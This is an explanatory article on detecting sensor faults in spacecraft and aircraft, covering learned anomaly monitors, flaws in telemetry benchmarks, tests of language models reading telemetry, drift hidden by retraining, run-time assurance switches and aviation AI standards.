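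A policy that compensates well can also hide the loss of a safety margin. The robot that Castan and Olivarez-Mendez simulated succeeded every time with one faulty thruster but much less often with four. An operator who learns about the first failure can end the mission while success is still nearly certain. Without a warning, the operator may not notice a problem until a failure that the policy can't handle. It therefore makes sense to let the policy compensate immediately and use a separate detector to decide whether the vehicle should continue.

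## Learned monitors that watch sensor data

The separate detector can be a neural network. Engineers train it on recordings of normal operation, and it then measures how far new sensor data differ from the patterns in those recordings. They don't have to write equations for the vehicle, which saves a lot of work on a satellite with thousands of sensors. But equations also describe which changes are physically possible, so a monitor without them has more trouble telling a change in the vehicle from a sensor error.

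### From readings to an alarm

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, describe two common designs. One predicts the next reading from recent ones. Suppose that a satellite's battery warms through 20.0, 20.2 and 20.4 °C. The network predicts 20.6, but the sensor reads 21.6. The anomaly score is the squared difference:

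(21.6 − 20.6)² = 1.0

The other design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. A few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, and it reconstructs data without those regularities badly. Take a battery with a temperature sensor at each end, where the two normally agree. The simplest autoencoder would store only their average:

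| Readings | Stored number | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 and 20 | 0 |
| 20 and 24 | 22 | 22 and 22 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 and 30 | 0 |

The score is the average of the squared errors. In the second row both errors are 2 degrees, so they give no hint of which sensor is wrong. In the third row the battery may be overheating, but the score is zero because the sensors still agree. (A real network might reconstruct 30 degrees badly if its training data never included such a temperature.)

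Engineers usually set the alarm threshold from scores on normal data. If 99% of those scores are below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 catches the faults in both examples and also flags 1% of normal data.

In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder that compresses 32 minutes of satellite telemetry into 16 numbers. They fit a curve to the highest 2% of anomaly scores and use it to set a threshold that only 1% of all scores should exceed. With a score every 30 seconds, about 29 scores a day would still exceed the threshold, so they merge detections less than six hours apart into one event, as satellite operators advised.

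Monitors that predict the next reading are particularly weak at detecting frozen sensors. After a few identical readings, the network may predict the same value again, so the anomaly score stays near zero. This may explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who rated monitors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. On frozen readings, a prediction network called GCAD scored 0 when it received only the faulty signal, and between 0.86 and 0.95 when it also received related signals.

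### Adding a cause to the alarm

A high score means that the data are unusual, which can have many causes. If one end of the battery reads 4 degrees warmer, the satellite may have turned that end towards the Sun, or the sensor may have drifted, and the score is 4 in both cases. A first winter in service can also raise the score. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists sensor degradation, environmental disturbances and new operating regimes as causes of drift in a monitor's data.

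Klymenko (2026) proves in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* that a real trend and a sensor drift of the same size produce identical statistics in a single signal, as long as the real quantity could have changed that fast. Because the proof is about the data, not the algorithm, it also applies to learned monitors.

Klymenko's own monitor uses classical tests. On simulated signals from a tank and a heated vessel, it detected 96.3% of 2,942 injected events, with 0.22 false alarms an hour. But of the 207 sensor drifts it detected from one signal, it attributed only two to the sensor and 176 to a real change.

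Adding a second sensor that measured the rate of change raised the number of correctly identified drifts to 198 out of 213. The monitor adds up the measured rate and compares the sum with the first sensor's readings. If the first sensor drifts by 0.02 units a second, the disagreement reaches 2 units after 100 seconds. Random errors in the rate sensor, at 0.05 units per reading, add up to about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 units over the same period. The method works here because the simulated rate sensor, unlike a real gyro, had no bias.

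A limit on how fast the real quantity can change, like the rate checks in flight computers, can also identify a cause. Adding this limit raised the share of sudden biases that Klymenko's monitor attributed to the sensor from zero to 99.1%. But the limit has to be right. When Klymenko added artificial events to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the background sometimes changed faster than the limit allowed, and the monitor mistook 24 of the 112 real shifts it detected for sensor errors. False alarms rose to 3.6 an hour. These figures come from one researcher, who designed both the monitor and its evaluation, but the failure on single-signal drifts is expected from the proof.

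When sensors measure related quantities, a monitor can check whether the relation between them has changed. According to *What Changed?* (2026), common drift detectors do this poorly. Those that track a model's prediction errors attribute every alarm to a changed relation, while those that track only the inputs attribute every alarm to new conditions. The paper proposes measuring both how new the conditions are and how much the relation has changed. For example, a battery's current and temperature might both be higher than before while the usual relation between them still holds. Either a drifting thermometer or a failing battery would break that relation, so the second measure narrows down the causes but does not identify which one is responsible.

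Known commands can explain other alarms. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes real telemetry in which the same kind of computer reset is normal if an operator commanded it and an anomaly otherwise. A monitor without the command log would have to treat the two alike. With the log, it is safer to predict a command's effect and check only the difference between the prediction and the measurement, as the A380 does with its control surfaces, than to silence the alarm after a command. Silencing it would also hide a fault that occurred during the manoeuvre.

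### The older NASA data

For years, researchers tested monitors mainly on two sets of NASA telemetry, one from the SMAP Earth-observation satellite and one from the Curiosity rover. Some of the anomaly labels in these datasets look wrong. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) shows a rover signal with a freeze that NASA labeled as an anomaly. Two nearly identical freezes in the same recording are unlabeled, so a monitor that detects all three is scored as raising two false alarms.

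The anomalies were also unrealistically common, making up 10.5% of the rover's test readings and 12.8% of the satellite's. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) found that simple methods outperformed the leading deep networks on both datasets.

Many studies also used a lenient scoring rule called point adjustment. If a monitor flags any reading during an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. Suppose anomalies last 500 readings each and make up 10% of the data, and a monitor flags 1% of readings at random. This monitor has a 99.3% chance of hitting each anomaly at least once. Its F1 is about 0.95 under point adjustment, but 0.02 under ordinary scoring.

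### ESA's benchmark and its follow-ups

Kotowski and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid these flaws. It covers 14 years of Mission 1 and 3.5 years of Mission 2, with 176 channels and 1.55 billion data points. Spacecraft operations engineers helped label the events. Mission 1 has 118 labelled anomalies and 78 "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and calibrations, while Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events.

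The benchmark scores whole events instead of single readings. Precision is the share of alarms that match an event, with a deduction for flagging too much normal data, and recall is the share of events that the monitor detects. The main score gives precision more weight, because every false alarm takes up an engineer's time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The best method on six channels of Mission 1 was a version of Telemanom, a prediction network from NASA, with extra steps to remove weak detections. It found 42% of events with almost no false alarms and scored 0.786. On all the channels it found 87% of events, but its precision fell from 0.999 to 0.050, so the great majority of its alarms were false. With more channels, something is more likely to look unusual. On all the channels of Mission 2, a plain limit at five standard deviations beat every network.

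Later studies report much higher scores. The table gives F0.5 for all events, including the rare nominal ones:

| Method | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at five standard deviations | 0.003 | 0.241 |
| Telemanom with weak detections removed | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| PitIA, an industrial monitor from 2025 | 0.424 | 0.882 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 0.700 | 0.698 |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different training and test periods. Alcarria and colleagues retrained their monitor every month on the previous month's data, which suits a new satellite without a long record. But they chose an autoencoder for Mission 1 and a clustering method for Mission 2 after examining the statistics of both complete missions, which an operator in the second month would not have had.

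The monitor's false-alarm rates are also less encouraging than its scores. It flagged 2.3% of normal data on Mission 1 and 19.9% on Mission 2, and the second rate would amount to about 73 days of false alarms a year. Merging nearby detections reduces the number of alarms but not the time they cover.

Training on labelled anomalies can help if an operator has enough of them. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry in a public contest based on Mission 1. The entry searches for short patterns that resemble known anomalies, then combines the evidence from each channel. It placed first, with a score of 0.931, on the part of the test data whose scores contestants could see during the contest, and third, with 0.853, on the hidden part.

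In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues tested networks that link channels whose readings normally rise and fall together. On all of Mission 1, the best network scored 0.781, with a recall of 63%. On six channels it found only about 1% of events, which suggests that it needs many related signals. These results need an independent check, because the paper reports identical figures for another network on two different missions.

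None of these scores measures how well a monitor separates faults from unusual but healthy operation, because flagging a planned calibration is counted as a correct detection in both the contest and the table. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only true anomalies on Mission 2, no method could reliably distinguish the nine in the test data from the many planned events. The agency also removed the channels' names and physical meanings to protect the missions, so researchers can't use this benchmark to test the physical constraints that might help most.

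### Language models as monitors

A large language model can read a list of numbers without any training on the vehicle. Liu and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, on simulated satellite data with faults in gyros and star trackers. The readings froze, jumped by a constant amount or drifted away from the truth. In one set of tests the model marked the anomalies directly, and in another it predicted the next readings and a program measured the errors. Prediction worked better, with these average F1 scores:

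| Monitor | One signal | Several signals, faulty sensor unused | Several signals, faulty sensor in the control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GCAD, trained on normal data | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Liu and colleagues compared the language models only with trained networks. With several signals, both language models did worse than a monitor that simply raised an alarm at every reading would have done. Half of the test readings were anomalous, so that monitor would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The language models tended to mistake normal fluctuations in the other signals for faults. Their longest unbroken alarm covered less than a tenth of an anomaly on average, so an operator would have seen scattered warnings.

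Qwen3 did better on a real case. On 12 July 2022, a gyro fault on a satellite spread through the attitude control system and caused structural damage. Liu and colleagues gave the model 2,000 seconds of data from 45 channels, with the fault beginning halfway through. The model raised an alarm promptly after the fault began, but it had raised two false alarms in the 1,000 seconds before, a rate of about seven an hour. Adding an example of normal data to the instructions removed both false alarms. When a program instead supplied the most similar stretch of past data, the model raised one false alarm that lasted more than four minutes.

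One event can't establish an error rate. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Liu and colleagues used models they could run on their own computers, because confidentiality rules prevent space organisations from sending telemetry to outside companies.

### When retraining hides a drift

Monitors need retraining because the behavior of healthy vehicles changes. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that a monitor that isn't updated after operating conditions change can raise false alarms indefinitely. The paper recommends suspending the alarms and retraining on data from the new conditions. If the change was a sensor fault, however, this procedure trains the monitor to treat the faulty readings as normal.

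Some systems retrain on the latest data at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened, which *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) calls blind adaptation. Suppose a temperature sensor drifts by 0.1 °C a month, and a monitor that retrains monthly compares each month's average reading with the previous month's. It raises an alarm if they differ by more than 1.5 °C. After two years the sensor is wrong by 2.4 °C, but the monitor has raised no alarm because the monthly difference was always 0.1 °C.

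The method of Alcarria and colleagues may have the same weakness, although they did not test for it. They limit changes in the alarm threshold to 5% a month, but twelve such increases would raise it by 80%. The network also changes every month, so a drifting sensor's scores might not rise at all.

Delaying the adaptation helps when faults develop quickly. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a monitor for ship motors, where an overheating fault took about two hours to become catastrophic. The monitor adapts only to data at least four hours old, so it can't learn to treat the fault as normal before the motor fails. For the drifting thermometer, the delay would have to exceed 15 months.

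A fixed reference protects better against slow drift. Engineers can keep recordings from just after a calibration and test every retrained monitor on them before it goes into service. If the new monitor gives these healthy recordings high scores, its baseline has moved. In the example, the baseline would be more than 1.5 °C away from the original data after 15 months, and the monitor would fail the check. The reference should cover a full year so that engineers can compare July with July and not mistake seasonal changes for drift.

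Even then, the vehicle itself may have aged. Scheduled calibration can distinguish this from a sensor error by giving the sensor a known input, such as the Earth's rotation for a gyro on a parked aircraft. Any difference between the reading and that input is an error in the instrument or its mounting, whatever the monitor has learned. However, calibration interrupts normal work, and a bad calibration creates a new error, as happened with the B-2 at Guam.

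### Run-time assurance

A monitor can also protect a vehicle by checking how close it is to danger, without judging the sensors at all. In run-time assurance, a complex controller flies the vehicle until it approaches a safety limit, and then a switch hands control to a simple backup. Engineers can't prove much about a large neural network, but they may be able to prove that the backup will recover the vehicle from any state in which the switch could act. (The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance works in a similar way, except that it takes over from a pilot.)

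The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. For a descending drone, the minimum height is

takeover height = descent speed × delay + descent speed² / (2 × upward acceleration)

A vehicle descending at 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The learned controller can take any action above that height as long as the vehicle descends no faster than 20 metres per second.

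Now suppose the altimeter reads 30 metres too high. The learned controller flies too low because it uses this reading. The switch uses it too, and hands over to the backup at a true height of 20 metres. The backup needs 50 metres, so the drone hits the ground. The switch and backup worked exactly as their designers had proved, but the proof assumed a correct height.

Engineers can widen the margin if they know how large the error could be. Raising the takeover height to 80 metres would cover a 30-metre error but not a larger fault, and it would keep the drone out of a lot of useful airspace. A separate sensor for the switch, such as a radar altimeter alongside a pressure altimeter, protects against more kinds of error. The backup should also need as few measurements as possible, for the same reason that aircraft have fallback control laws that do not use airspeed.

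A false reading can also cause a takeover when nothing is wrong, much as two frozen vanes led the A321's computers to override its pilots near Pamplona. Today's learned monitors would be poor triggers for a takeover because they raise too many false alarms. At the rate Klymenko measured on recorded signals, 3.6 an hour, a backup would take control needlessly about every 17 minutes. It is more realistic to use these alarms to call for an inspection or to widen a safety margin temporarily.

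### Aviation guidance

Standards for run-time assurance are older than those for machine learning. ASTM International first published F3269, a standard on using run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions, in 2017. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, a development standard for aviation products that contain machine learning.

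In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people and systems that work with them. A monitor that warns a pilot about a suspect sensor would probably fall into the first group. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

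In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes the evidence a developer would need to show that the system performs safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions its developers designed it for. The developer would also have to test the system's robustness, show that the training data are representative, monitor performance in service, control changes to the configuration, and connect this work to the aircraft's safety assessment.

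A sensible declaration for a sensor monitor would include sensor faults as well as weather and manoeuvres. It would state how much bias, delay or missing data the monitor can tolerate, and engineers would test those limits on faults that were absent from training. Configuration control also makes routine retraining harder to justify, because every new set of weights changes an approved system. That would slow the monthly updates that satellite researchers favour, but it would give engineers a regular occasion to check each new version against the fixed reference data.
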